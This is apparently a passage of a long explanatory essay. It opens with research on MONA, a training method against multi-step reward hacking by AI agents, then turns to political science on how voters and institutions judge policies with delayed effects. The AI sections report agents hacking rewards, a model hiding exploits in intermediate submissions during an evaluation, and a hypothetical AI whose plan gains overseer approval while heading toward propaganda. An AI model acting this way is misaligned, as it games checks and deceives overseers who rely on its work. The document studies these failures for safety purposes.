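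Filan thinks the example exaggerates what MONA would lose. When Lee returned to the board, he took the move seriously, and commentators partly understood it once they had seen it. A strong overseer might therefore have approved of it, though a good amateur probably wouldn't have. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of an amateur-level program and measuring how far the trained program surpasses its overseer. Lindner liked the idea but didn't promise to try it.

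Mathematics gives a reason to expect the agent to do somewhat better than its overseer. Suppose an expert usually migrates databases without a trial run of the refunds and succeeds 75% of the time, but correctly predicts that a trial run would raise this to 90%. An agent that imitates the expert would usually skip the trial, while one that perfectly maximises the expert's forecasts would run it and succeed at least 90% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent that perfectly maximises the forecasts never does worse than the expert, as long as the forecasts accurately describe how the expert would do from each point onwards.

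This fits Lindner's experience that, in research, recognising a good proposal is much easier than thinking of one. But the proof covers only the reward developers measure, and it assumes forecasts that are hard to make when consequences are months away.

### Can the overseer's foresight be trusted?

Liang and colleagues would object to this reliance on forecasts, because their chatbots learned to give false advice when shoppers rated it too early. MONA can't prevent such advice, because it targets hacks that take several steps, and a flattering or false reply takes only one.

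Farquhar and colleagues accept this. They think hindsight feedback remedies single-step hacking but brings back multi-step hacking, and they would rather deal with flattery in other ways. They favour scalable oversight, which means helping people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, for example by having AI systems debate whether a step is good. They argue that this will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities, but they haven't compared it with hindsight feedback in an experiment.

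The two groups worry about an AI influencing different things. It can influence the forecast under foresight feedback, and the outcome or how people measure it under hindsight feedback. The shopping chatbot had little control over whether a television had 8K resolution, so checking the result was safe. An agent that runs a company's accounts could change the figures people use to judge it, so an independent forecast may be safer in that case.

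Relying on an overseer's forecast can also reintroduce multi-step hacks. Filan raised an objection from a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo, who imagined an AI writing a book. An overseer reads the first paragraph, expects the book to sell well, and approves, without realising that the book will turn into propaganda for AI. The overseer has rewarded the first step of a bad plan because they expected a good result.

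Lindner agreed that such a plan could earn high approval, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because each small step towards it would also have to look better to the overseer than honest work. Filan thought the risk was greatest when overseers can foresee that a result will look good but not how the agent will get it, because overseers who foresee less won't reward the plan and those who foresee more will reject it. Lindner conceded that a prediction market could go wrong this way, since some traders may correctly bet on a high reward that the agent will earn by cheating.

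MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacking, even if training works perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the path to a hack might happen to look best at every step. An agent might also develop goals of its own in training and pursue them even though its rewards don't encourage this.

### Whether to use it now

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought the possible harm was still limited and developers could mostly detect and fix reward hacking, so they recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. They warned that training against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect.

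One of their reasons has since weakened. A team member said in the comments under the blog post that there wasn't much serious reward hacking yet, let alone the multi-step kind. But during METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions. These exploits fit the definition of a multi-step hack, because the submissions were useful mainly for what they made possible later. This doesn't show that training on outcomes caused the behaviour or that MONA would have prevented it.

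Tests on realistic language-model agents are still missing. The original language-model experiments had only two steps each. Lindner said in 2025 that the team had wanted more realistic experiments, but its agents had been too weak to learn from them. He expected such experiments to have become much easier since then, but most of the team had moved on to other work. Heath's follow-up used only the grid. In May 2026, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, which proposes a different defence, still listed hacking over many turns as future work.

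*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training chatbots on whole simulated conversations. The reward model's scores kept rising, but results on a separate test, MindEval, improved and then declined. The chatbots had learned some of the same tricks as chatbots trained on single replies, such as asking several questions at once. Single-reply training already optimises one step at a time, as MONA requires, so MONA would probably not have prevented those tricks.

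Developers who keep outcomes out of training can still learn from them. MONA agents tend to look worse on the rewards they train on, so Farquhar and colleagues say that revealing their advantage takes a good separate evaluation, which late consequences could provide. If the quarterly refunds fail, the developers can find out why and teach overseers to disapprove of deleting fields without a trial run. The agent still never earns a reward for refunds that only appear to work. If the developers always kept the version of the agent with the best results, some of the pressure from outcomes would return, but choosing among a few versions gives an exploit far fewer chances to develop than training on every action does.

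## How well do voters judge policies whose effects come late and have many causes?

Long before people rated AI, voters had to judge policies whose effects came late and had many causes. People may not learn whether a flood wall works until the officials who funded it have left office. The president's policies are only one cause of economic growth, along with the central bank, Congress, foreign demand and luck. Political scientists have spent decades studying how people vote in these conditions.

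### Rewarding good times and punishing bad ones

In *The Responsible Electorate* (1966), V. O. Key argued that voters often reward or punish a government for how it has run the country. Political scientists call this retrospective voting, and Morris Fiorina developed the idea in *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981). Voters can do this without understanding monetary policy, because they know whether life has got better or worse under the present government and can keep or replace it. Politicians who expect people to vote this way have a reason to find policies that work.

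Judging incumbents on their record is difficult. Moffett's *Identification of an Upper Bound for Retrospective Voting* summarises the account in Healy and Malhotra's 2013 research review, *Retrospective Voting Reconsidered*, as four stages: observation, evaluation, attribution and manifestation in the vote. After a flood, for example, voters have to find out how much damage there was, judge whether that was a lot for such a storm, and work out whether the mayor, the governor or the president was responsible. They then need an acceptable alternative to vote for.

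Voters can fail at any of these stages. Berry and Howell (2007) found that voters punished school board members for falling test scores only when the media had made education a prominent issue. Delay mostly interferes with observation, because the result hasn't arrived by election day, while having many causes mostly interferes with attribution. Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters often follow a sensible logic but also make mistakes that psychologists would predict.

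### Why the last year counts most

Early researchers paid little attention to which part of a term voters were judging. Achen notes that Harold Gosnell and his co-workers used four-year economic changes in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania but one-year changes in corn prices in Iowa, and never tested one span against the other. Later work showed that in American presidential elections, economic growth in the election year strongly predicts how well the president's party does, while growth in the first three years of the term barely predicts it.

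Elections are partly a matter of luck, because presidents don't control when recessions come. If the 2008 financial crisis had begun a year later, John McCain might have beaten Barack Obama.

Healy and Lenz investigated why voters respond mainly to the election-year economy in *Substituting the End for the Whole* (2014). Most voters said they gave all four years of a president's economic record roughly equal weight, with slightly more for recent ones, which suggests that they don't care only about the recent past. The researchers then showed people graphs of the economy in each year of an unnamed president's term. People rated Bill Clinton's first term well above Jimmy Carter's, although total growth was higher under Carter.

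Suppose the economy grows by 5%, 4%, 3% and 0% over one president's term, and by 0%, 1%, 3% and 4% over another's. The first economy ends up 12.5% larger and the second 8.2% larger, but the second grows faster in the final year. In more than two dozen studies, Healy and Lenz found that people consistently based their ratings on the final year. When people also saw total growth over the term, they stopped giving that year extra weight.

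"Substituting the End for the Whole" (Healy and Lenz, 2014) concludes that voters want to know total economic growth over a president's term but rarely see it, because governments and news media report recent changes. Without noticing, they judge the whole term by its end, much as the peak-end rule would suggest. If this explanation is right, publishing the total would largely solve the problem.

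Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, give a reason to doubt that voters judge past performance well. They had people play a game in which an "allocator" paid them over a series of rounds, followed by an election in which they could keep or replace it. The researchers told participants to weight all the payments equally and paid them for choosing well. Participants still gave recent payments too much weight if they learned about the election only shortly before it. Rhetoric that drew attention to recent performance had the same effect, and the result of an unrelated lottery also influenced their choices.

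These findings are compatible if people find it hard to add up a long series of results. With a published total, they don't have to add, but they still do if they are only told to weight every round equally. People who know from the start that they will have to judge may also keep better track.

### How fast the past fades

In *The effect of economic changes on voters' choices is strong*, Bailey (2021) used data on individual voters in 34 countries to estimate how quickly the economy's influence on them fades. He found a half-life of about 1.4 years, meaning that a percentage point of growth measured over the past 1.4 years affects support for the government about half as much as a percentage point of current growth. The effect of growth measured over the past five years is close to zero.

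But economies usually grow more in five years than in one. If the effect halves every 1.4 years, the weight on each percentage point is

weight = 0.5^(years/1.4),

which is 0.61 for growth over the past year and 0.14 for growth over the past four. With steady growth of 2% a year, the economy grows by 2% in one year and 8.2% in four. Multiplying each by its weight gives about 1.2 and 1.1, so the two periods have a similar influence overall. Bailey concludes that voters can still hold governments to account for a whole term.

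This is only partly reassuring. Total growth over four years matters because there is more of it, but each percentage point still counts for much less. A government choosing between a policy that adds one point of growth soon and one that adds two points after the election would have a strong reason to choose the first.

*More Misinformed than Myopic* (2014) challenges the idea that voters are short-sighted at all. In a survey about the 2012 American election, the researchers randomly assigned participants to judge economic changes over either the past year or a longer period. LSE's *When evaluating a president's economic performance voters look across their entire record* explains that the election suited this test because the economy looked different over the two periods. Growth had been sluggish recently but had improved a lot since Obama took office. The budget deficit had fallen over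 the past year but was far above its 2008 level.

Participants could tell the two periods apart, but they were no more accurate about the past year than about the longer one. The period they considered had no consistent effect on whether they held Obama responsible. The study covered a single election, and people who are wrong about every year may still give the last one the most weight. But the findings weaken the case that publishing totals is a complete remedy, since many people may never see the figures or may not believe them. Alt and colleagues (2016) found that retrospective voting depends heavily on a trusted, neutral source of information, such as Denmark's central bank.

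*Quality Control*, a book by Hart and Matthews, reports eleven experiments with similarly mixed findings. Participants gave extra weight to recent results when they followed a government's performance over time, but they also made reasonable use of the information they had and often compared performance with a benchmark.

### Paying for relief but not for preparation

Disaster policy gives a clearer test of delay, because researchers can separate government spending before a disaster from spending after it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes in almost every American county for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, so that its usual politics wouldn't distort the results, and removed national swings.

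Relief was mostly direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood control and contingency planning for earthquakes. The table gives spending per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
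| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

The preparedness figures exclude a programme of grants to fire departments that grew rapidly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, mostly to prepare for terrorism. Including those grants raises the 2004 figure to $3.55, still about a twentieth of relief spending.

Voters rewarded the president's party for relief but showed no response, on average, to preparedness. A check that left out each election in turn gave five estimates of the response to preparedness. Four were slightly negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

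Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of disaster damage in one election cycle and about $15 in total. When a county received 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles, damage in the next cycle fell by 0.11% to 0.13%. That reduction was worth more than the extra spending because disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year, while the government spent $195 million on preparedness. But much of the benefit arrived after the election at which voters could have rewarded it.

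Short-sightedness is only one possible reason for the difference. Relief gives money to individuals, while a flood wall protects everyone, so voters may prefer private benefits. News coverage of rescue efforts is also more dramatic than coverage of drainage works. And to appreciate a flood wall, people have to imagine the damage it prevented.

The sums also came to only about a dollar per person over three years, which few voters would notice. Their lack of response therefore doesn't show how they would react to a large, visible programme.

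Later research suggests that people value preparation more when they understand it. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) summarises a study by Michael Bechtel and a colleague at Washington University in St. Louis, who attribute opposition to preparedness spending to a lack of information or misconceptions about its advantages over relief, rather than to a lack of experience with disasters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public support for such spending. But that support doesn't necessarily turn into votes, because someone who wants a flood wall may not know on election day whether the president's party paid for one.

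### Who is responsible?

Voters who observe a result correctly still have to decide who caused it, and the design of the political system can make this easier or harder. In *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* (1993), Powell and Whitten studied 102 elections in 19 industrialised democracies and rated each government on "clarity of responsibility". Responsibility is clear when one united party governs alone with a majority, and less clear when several parties share power or the opposition controls the upper house or important committees. The economy affected the governing parties' vote more where responsibility was clearer.

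Many later studies support this. For example, some found that voters connect the economy less closely to the national government when regional governments share control of economic policy. But Moffett also cites Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2017), who compared countries and found no evidence that political institutions affect the strength of economic voting. The studies disagree partly because countries are hard to compare, since they differ in many other ways and hold few elections.

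Studies of individual voters show the mistakes more directly. *Attribution Errors in Federalist Systems* (Sances, 2017) found that voters punished the president's party for increases in local property taxes, which presidents don't set. In *Attributing Blame* (2008), Malhotra and Kuo asked people which officials were to blame for the deaths and damage in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. When people saw the officials' party affiliations, they put more blame on those from the opposing party. When they also saw the officials' jobs, they relied more on each official's responsibilities.

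Voters can also fail to blame anyone. De Benedictis-Kessner (2018), in *How Attribution Inhibits Accountability*, linked public transport users' records of delays to their answers in a survey. People whose trains were late noticed the poor service, but it didn't affect their opinion of the government until the researcher told them which officials were responsible for public transport.

A list of officials' duties worked here because late trains are fairly easy to trace to the people who run them. Even economists may disagree about how much the president, the central bank and foreign demand each contributed to a recession, so knowing officials' duties wouldn't settle the question.

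### Blame for sharks, droughts and oil prices

Two studies suggest that voters reward and punish politicians for economic results outside their control. Justin Wolfers (2002) found that oil-producing US states tended to re-elect their governors when the price of oil rose and remove them when it fell, though governors can't control that price. Andrew Leigh (2009) studied 268 national elections and found that an extra percentage point of world growth helped a government more than an extra point of growth relative to the rest of the world.

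Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels made the best-known argument that voters blame politicians blindly. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they estimated that shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916 reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that November. They also argued that voters punish governments for droughts and floods, and estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states were too dry or too wet.

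Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) checked the shark result in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* They collected every recorded fatal shark attack in American history and county presidential election results from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect also shrank when they made other reasonable choices in the analysis, such as correcting for changes in town boundaries.

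They then ran the same kind of analysis on states and elections without shark attacks and often found effects as large as the one in New Jersey, so ordinary regional swings could explain the original result. Other evidence of irrational blame has met similar objections. Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010) reported that a win by the local college football team shortly before an election raised the governing party's vote by about 1.6 percentage points, but Fowler and Montagnes (2015) argued that this result was probably due to chance.

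The evidence about sharks and football is weak. The findings on oil prices and world growth are harder to dismiss, because they cover many elections and involve factors that plainly affect people's incomes.

Moffett tried to measure retrospective voting under nearly ideal conditions. Local trade union branches elect leaders whose main task is to protect members' pay and working conditions, and there are no political parties to confuse matters. Moffett compared branches in industries that the Covid-19 recession hit hard with those in industries it hardly affected. In the badly hit industries, the odds that a leader stayed in office fell by 16%. If leaders normally stay in office 80% of the time, that would reduce the figure to about 77%.

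Moffett considers this a surprisingly weak response to such severe hardship. But union leaders didn't cause the pandemic, so a small effect could also mean that members knew not to blame them.

### Why a rational voter might respond to a hurricane

Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg prove in *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018) that rational voters would usually take account of events outside a politician's control. The whole dispute rests on the assumption that they would ignore such events. A governor can't cause a hurricane, but the damage depends partly on how well the governor maintained the flood defences, so voters can learn something about the governor from it that they couldn't see in good weather.

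The following invented numbers show how this works. Suppose voters think there is a two-thirds chance that their governor is competent and a one-half chance that the challenger is. Without a hurricane, they learn nothing new and always re-elect the governor. If a hurricane comes, the flood defences hold 90% of the time under a competent governor and 40% of the time under an incompetent one. When the defences hold, the chance that the governor is competent becomes

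(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.4) = 82%,

and voters re-elect the governor. When the defences fail, the chance drops to 25%, below the challenger's 50%, and voters choose the challenger. The defences hold 73% of the time overall, so the hurricane reduces the governor's chance of re-election from 100% to 73%, although nobody blames the governor for the weather.

Now suppose voters start out thinking that the governor has only a one-third chance of being competent.

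| | Governor probably competent (2/3) | Governor probably not (1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Re-election without a hurricane | 100% | 0% |
| Re-election after a hurricane | 73% | 57% |
| Chance that the next governor is competent, without a hurricane | 67% | 50% |
| Chance that the next governor is competent, after a hurricane | 73% | 52% |

In the second column, the hurricane helps the governor, who would certainly have lost without it. In both columns, voters who use the new information are more likely to end up with a competent governor, so ignoring the hurricane's effects would be a mistake.

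Disasters don't always reveal more. In a more general example, Ashworth and colleagues write the result that voters see as

result = (politician's quality − severity of the disaster)^k + chance.

Suppose a good politician has quality 1.5 and a bad one has quality 1. Voters can tell the two apart more easily when their average results differ more.

| k | Gap without a disaster | Gap with a disaster of severity 0.75 |
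|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

When k is 1, a disaster lowers every politician's results by the same amount. Voters can add the damage back and judge the politician as they would have anyway, so re-election rates shouldn't change. Earlier researchers had this case in mind. Disasters make differences in quality easier to see if k is below 1, as with the flood defences, and harder to see if k is above 1. In either case, re-election rates should change even if every voter is rational.

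The proof shows that a fall in the governing party's vote after a disaster isn't enough to prove voters irrational, but it doesn't show that real voters reason the way it describes. The same caution applies to studies finding that good relief work reduces the loss of votes, which researchers have often taken as evidence that voters are rational.

To tell whether voters are learning from an event or blaming politicians blindly, researchers need to know how voters rated the politician beforehand and what the event could have revealed. If voters are learning about flood defences, the losses should fall mostly on governors whose defences failed, and unpopular governors whose defences held should gain. Blind blame would hurt both groups. It is harder to think of anything a shark attack could reveal about a president, so the proof is a better defence of voters who respond to floods than of those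 who respond to shark attacks.

### Punishing the past or choosing for the future

The voters in this proof consider the past only to decide who will govern better next time. Political scientists call this selection. Sanctioning, by contrast, means punishing bad conduct to give politicians a reason to behave well. The two can conflict. Suppose a governor neglects the flood defences but is clearly more capable than the challenger. Voters who care only about the next term will re-elect the governor, and a governor who expects this has no electoral reason to maintain the defences.

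In *Democratic Accountability and Retrospective Voting* (2012), Jonathan Woon tested whether voters use past behaviour only as a clue to what a politician is like, as a purely forward-looking voter would, or reward and punish it. Participants played a laboratory voting game in which they couldn't directly observe a politician's relevant characteristics. They showed a strong tendency to reward good past performance and punish bad performance, even when the theory predicted otherwise.

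Further experiments suggested two reasons. Working out a politician's hidden qualities from past behaviour is difficult, and a simple rule of reward and punishment avoids it. People also seemed to value holding politicians to account for its own sake. This may lead them to choose a worse politician for the next term, but it makes the threat of punishment believable.

The laboratory game was much simpler than an election, and its participants learned the relevant results before they voted. A governor who neglects a flood wall may be re-elected several times before a storm exposes the neglect, even by voters who would punish it if they saw it.

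## How do officials and institutions respond when outcomes come too late for the vote?

A governor who expects no storm before the next election may prefer to spend flood-wall money on something voters will notice. Officials pander when they choose what voters currently believe is right over what they themselves have reason to think is right. Pandering is most tempting when voters won't learn the result until after the election.

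### When the popular choice is the safe one

Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts (2001) modelled an incumbent who must choose between a popular policy and an unpopular one and has private information about which is better. Shotts calls choosing the better policy against public opinion "true leadership", according to Stanford's business school, where he teaches. Whether that choice helps the incumbent win depends on how likely voters are to learn the result before they vote.

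In a close race, voters keep an incumbent who made the popular choice unless they learn that it was wrong, but they keep one who made the unpopular choice only if they learn that it was right. Stanford GSB (2011) calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof".

Suppose that, based on the incumbent's information, the unpopular policy has a 70% chance of being right, and let q be the chance that voters learn the result before the election. The incumbent's chance of re-election is then (1 − q) + 0.3q after choosing the popular policy and 0.7q after choosing the unpopular one.

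| Chance that voters learn the result in time | Re-election after the popular choice | Re-election after the unpopular choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 35% |
| 80% | 44% | 56% |
| 100% | 30% | 70% |

The unpopular policy gives the better chance of re-election only if q is above 1/(2 × 0.7), or about 71%. Even if the incumbent is certain the unpopular policy is right, q must be above 50%. For the flood wall, q is roughly the chance of a storm before the vote, as in the hurricane example from Ashworth and colleagues. If a serious storm comes in 5% of years, the chance of at least one in a four-year term is about 19%.

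Incumbents who are far ahead or far behind have less reason to pander, since one decision is unlikely to change the election result. Canes-Wrone and Shotts later studied real presidents and found, according to Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics*, that those with approval ratings well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. This fits the model, although unusually popular presidents may differ from others in ways unrelated to pandering.

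In the model, an incumbent who needs to impress voters may also do the opposite and choose an unpopular policy they believe is wrong, because doing so suggests they have inside knowledge.

Pandering can also distort the information that officials give each other. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models legislators who share private evidence before choosing a policy together. Under some conditions, they have an electoral reason to misreport that evidence so that their colleagues adopt the popular policy.

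The law article *Over-Accountability* uses its title as the name for this general problem. Poorly informed voters, even fully rational ones, will sometimes reward bad decisions, and making officials more accountable to them then makes government worse.

### Policies that hurt first and help later

Judging governments by results can correct voters' mistaken beliefs about policy. Bischoff and Siemers (2013) modelled parties that can win an election by promising a popular but harmful policy. The economy then does badly and voters blame the party at the next election, so parties have some reason to choose a better policy.

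This correction works only if the results arrive before the vote. Raising pension contributions or cutting public debt usually costs people something now and benefits them later. If the election comes between the costs and the benefits, voters who judge by results will punish the good policy for its early costs and become more convinced of the mistaken belief that later results would have corrected.

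Suppose an incumbent would normally have a 50% chance of re-election. Voters' mistaken beliefs move this by 5 percentage points in favour of the bad policy, and visible results move it by 8 points in favour of whichever policy seems to be working.

| What voters see before the election | Re-election with the good policy | Re-election with the bad policy |
|---|---|---|
| The full results | 53% | 47% |
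| Only the early results | 37% | 63% |

In the second row, an incumbent who cares only about re-election will choose the bad policy. One who also cares about results might not. Suppose another term is worth 1 to the incumbent, and the good policy's later success is worth x to an incumbent who is still in office to see it. The good policy is the better choice if

0.37 × (1 + x) > 0.63,

which means that x must be above 0.70. If incumbency adds 20 points to the chance of re-election whichever policy is chosen, the chances become 57% and 83%, and x needs to be only 0.46. So an electoral advantage that makes incumbents harder to remove can also make it easier for them to adopt policies with late benefits.

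### Seeing the decision or seeing the result

When voters can't see the results yet, showing them more of what officials do can lead expert officials to ignore what only they know. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that seeing an expert's action can be harmful even when seeing its consequence is helpful.

One of his applications is investment funds. Suppose a fund manager must decide whether to buy shares in a young company that is equally likely to succeed or fail. The manager is equally likely to be good or bad, and neither the manager nor the investors know which. A good manager's research always favours buying if the company will succeed, but is no better than a coin toss if it will fail. A bad manager's research is no better than a coin toss in either case. The manager wants only to look like a good manager.

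If managers follow their research, investors who see both the decision and what happened to the company should estimate the chance that the manager is good as follows.

| | Company succeeds | Company fails |
|---|---|---|
| Manager bought | 67% | 50% |
| Manager didn't buy | 0% | 50% |

Buying never looks worse than not buying, and it looks much better if the company succeeds. So a manager will buy even when their research is negative. If every manager buys, the decision is right only half the time and investors learn nothing about which managers are good.

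If investors see only whether the decision turned out well, not what it was, the manager does best by following the research, which makes the decision right 62.5% of the time. A good result raises investors' estimate of the chance that the manager is able from 50% to 60%, and a bad one lowers it to 33%.

Seeing the decision isn't always harmful. If success and failure are equally likely and buying makes the better impression, as here, managers will still follow their research as long as

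(good managers' advantage on failures) / (their advantage on successes) ≥ (chance that research favours a failure) / (chance that it favours a success).

"Advantage" means how much more often a good manager's research is right than a bad one's. In the example, the left side is 0/0.5 = 0 and the right side is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67, so the condition fails. It would hold if good managers' research favoured failing companies at most 25% of the time instead of 50%. Investors could then safely watch the decisions and would learn more about the managers. Watching is risky when ability shows mainly in one kind of choice, because every manager then wants to be seen making that choice.

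Investors also have trouble committing not to look at a manager's decision. Once the manager has decided, they always want to know the decision, and the decision can be most informative in exactly the cases where they should have promised not to look.

Late consequences make conformity more tempting. Prat gives the example of a large health reform, whose provisions voters can read immediately but whose effects take years to appear. Only the fear of visible failure deters an expert from conforming, so the less likely people are to see the consequences, the less likely they must be to see the action if the expert is not to conform. In the fund example, if investors always learn the result, the manager will follow the research as long as the investors' chance of seeing the decision is at most 29%. That limit falls to 15% if they learn the result half the time, and to about 3% if they learn it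 one time in ten.

Prat suggests that governments should therefore avoid publishing decisions before people can see the consequences. He notes that Sweden, despite its strong freedom-of-information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government implements it. But delaying publication helps only with internal advice and discussion, since a government can't hide a health reform from patients. The model also leaves out officials who take bribes or do no work, and secrecy makes them harder to catch.

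The evidence from investment for Prat's theory is suggestive at best. He cites a 1992 finding that pension funds' share investments did worse than those of mutual funds, although professional investors monitor pension funds closely and discuss strategy with the managers. The theory predicts this, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

Even seeing the consequences can do harm. In *Costly transparency*, Fox and Van Weelden show that it may push an expert towards the choice most likely to be right, which isn't always the best choice when some mistakes do more damage than others. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance of a flood. A flood without barriers would cause a loss of 10, while putting them up needlessly would cause a loss of 2. Doing nothing is right 70% of the time, but its average loss is 3, compared with 1.4 for putting up the barriers. An official who wants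 a record of correct predictions will still do nothing.

### When to leave decisions to unelected officials

One way to remove officials' temptation to pander is to take away the public's power to dismiss them. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), work out when this is worth doing. Officials in their model know which of two policies is right for the public. Some share the public's aims and others want the opposite, and voters can't tell them apart. There is one decision before an election and one after it.

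Suppose the popular policy has a 60% chance of being right, 70% of officials share the public's aims, and voters learn no results before the election. The average number of right decisions out of two is then

- 1.2 if voters decide both questions by referendum;
- 1.4 if an unelected official, whom Maskin and Tirole call a judge, decides both;
- 1.3 if an elected official who badly wants to stay in office decides, because that official will follow public opinion before the election and personal aims after it.

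In this situation, electing the official is never the best option, because its score is always the average of the other two.

This changes if voters may learn the result before the election. Let q again be the chance that they do, and let v be how much staying in office is worth to an official compared with getting the policy they want now. Elected officials may all follow public opinion if v(1 − 2q) > 1. If vq > 1, even officials who don't share the public's aims can be induced to choose the right policy before the election. With v = 2, the results are as follows.

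| Chance that voters learn the result in time | What elected officials do before the election | Right decisions out of two |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | May all choose the popular policy | 1.3 if they do |
| 25% to 50% | Mostly follow their own aims, but some with other aims choose the right policy because it is popular | At least 1.46 |
| Above 50% | Choose the right policy | 1.7 |

The unelected official still averages 1.4 in every row, so elections come out ahead once feedback is fast enough. Unelected officials do better when feedback is slow, or when the question is technical and the public has little idea of the answer. Elected officials also have less reason to pay for expert analysis, since the experts may recommend something that would get them voted out.

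But when officials care more about a decision than about keeping their jobs, as they might when deciding whether to go to war, they have no reason to pander. Electing them is better than appointing them in such cases, because voters can use the decision to identify and remove officials with the wrong aims. Since voters can't remove unelected officials, Maskin and Tirole argue that those officials should have narrower powers, as courts do when they can rule only on the cases brought before them.

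Comparisons between American states provide some evidence that officials act differently depending on how they get and keep their jobs. Maskin and Tirole cite studies that found lower household electricity prices in states that elect their regulators, and more employment-discrimination charges in states where judges face re-election. These differences don't show which decisions were better, because a low electricity price could reflect either good regulation or too little investment in power lines.

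*An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice* (Woon, 2014) tested a version of the model in a laboratory. Participants playing voters re-elected politicians more often after popular choices, as the theory predicted, but they also tended to favour incumbents regardless of what the incumbents had chosen. Most of those playing politicians followed their own policy interests instead of pandering, although this earned them less on average. Only half of the voters were willing to give up their power to punish the politician, even though giving it up would generally have led to better decisions.

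The experiment suggests that ordinary people pander less than the theory predicts. It is weaker evidence about professional politicians, because elections tend to remove those who ignore what wins votes.

### Moving the judgement to another time

Other institutions leave elected officials in charge of most decisions but change what people judge, when, and who does the judging.

| Institution | What is judged | When | By whom |
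|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank with an inflation target | Its forecast, and later actual inflation | When it sets interest rates, and again about two years later | Legislators, investors and the press |
| Audit office | How officials spent money or ran a programme | During or after the programme | Appointed auditors |
| Budget office | The predicted cost of a bill | Before legislators vote on it | Appointed economists |
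| Pilot | The effects on people who received the policy, compared with others | Before the government extends it | Researchers |
| Expiry date | Whether a law should continue | On a date set in the law | The legislators then in office |

Central banks come closest to solving the problem of delay by judging a forecast. A change in interest rates has its main effect on inflation only after a year or two, so today's inflation is a poor guide to today's decisions. Lars Svensson (1997), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, proposed treating the bank's own forecast as its target in the meantime. In his basic model, a change in interest rates takes two years to affect inflation, and the bank sets them so that

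forecast inflation in two years = target inflation.

Suppose a central bank's inflation target is 2%, its two-year forecast at current interest rates is 3%, and each percentage point added to interest rates lowers inflation in two years by half a point. The bank should then raise rates by two points. If it publishes the forecast, outsiders can immediately see whether its decision fits its target, and can question its assumptions.

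The weakness is that the bank judges itself by its own prediction, so a bank that wants to keep rates low can forecast that inflation will fall. Even an honest forecast can be badly wrong. In November 2021, the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following spring, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices. This result came too late to improve the decisions of 2021, but it led the Bank to commission a review of its forecasting by Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, who recommended better models and more use of alternative scenarios.

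Evidence that inflation targeting improves results is mixed. In *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2004), Ball and Sheridan compared seven rich countries that had adopted inflation targets with thirteen that hadn't. Inflation fell more in the countries with targets, but it had started higher there, and the advantage disappeared once they accounted for this. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publishing forecasts, which is only one part of the policy.

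### Auditors, budget offices and pilots

In Maskin and Tirole's model, an audit office raises q, the chance that voters learn before they vote whether a decision was right. The office should usually be unelected, because elected auditors might pander to voters too.

Brazil provides unusually good evidence that such information affects elections. In 2003, the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. Some audits came out before the 2004 mayoral elections and others after. Ferraz and Finan (*Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, 2008) compared mayors whose audits found the same amount of corruption. When auditors found two violations, publishing them before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, and by more where local radio could spread the news.

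The government chose which municipalities to audit by lottery, so the results can't be explained by better mayors being audited at a more convenient time. But the auditors were looking for misspending that had already happened. They could similarly inspect a flood wall's concrete, though they would have to predict how well it would hold.

Budget offices make such predictions before a law passes. The US Congressional Budget Office usually estimates a bill's effects over ten years. This informs legislators about costs that will arrive after the next election, but it also gives them a reason to design laws around the ten-year limit. Congress set its 2001 tax cuts to expire at the end of 2010, partly because Senate rules made it harder to pass cuts that would add to deficits beyond that period. Congress made most of the cuts permanent in 2013.

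A pilot can replace some of this prediction with measurement. In the late 1990s, Mexico introduced Progresa, which paid poor families if their children attended school and went for health checks. The government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start first, and the other 186 joined about a year and a half later. Researchers compared the two groups and found that the payments increased school enrolment, especially at secondary level. A government from a different party took office in 2000, and it kept and expanded the programme.

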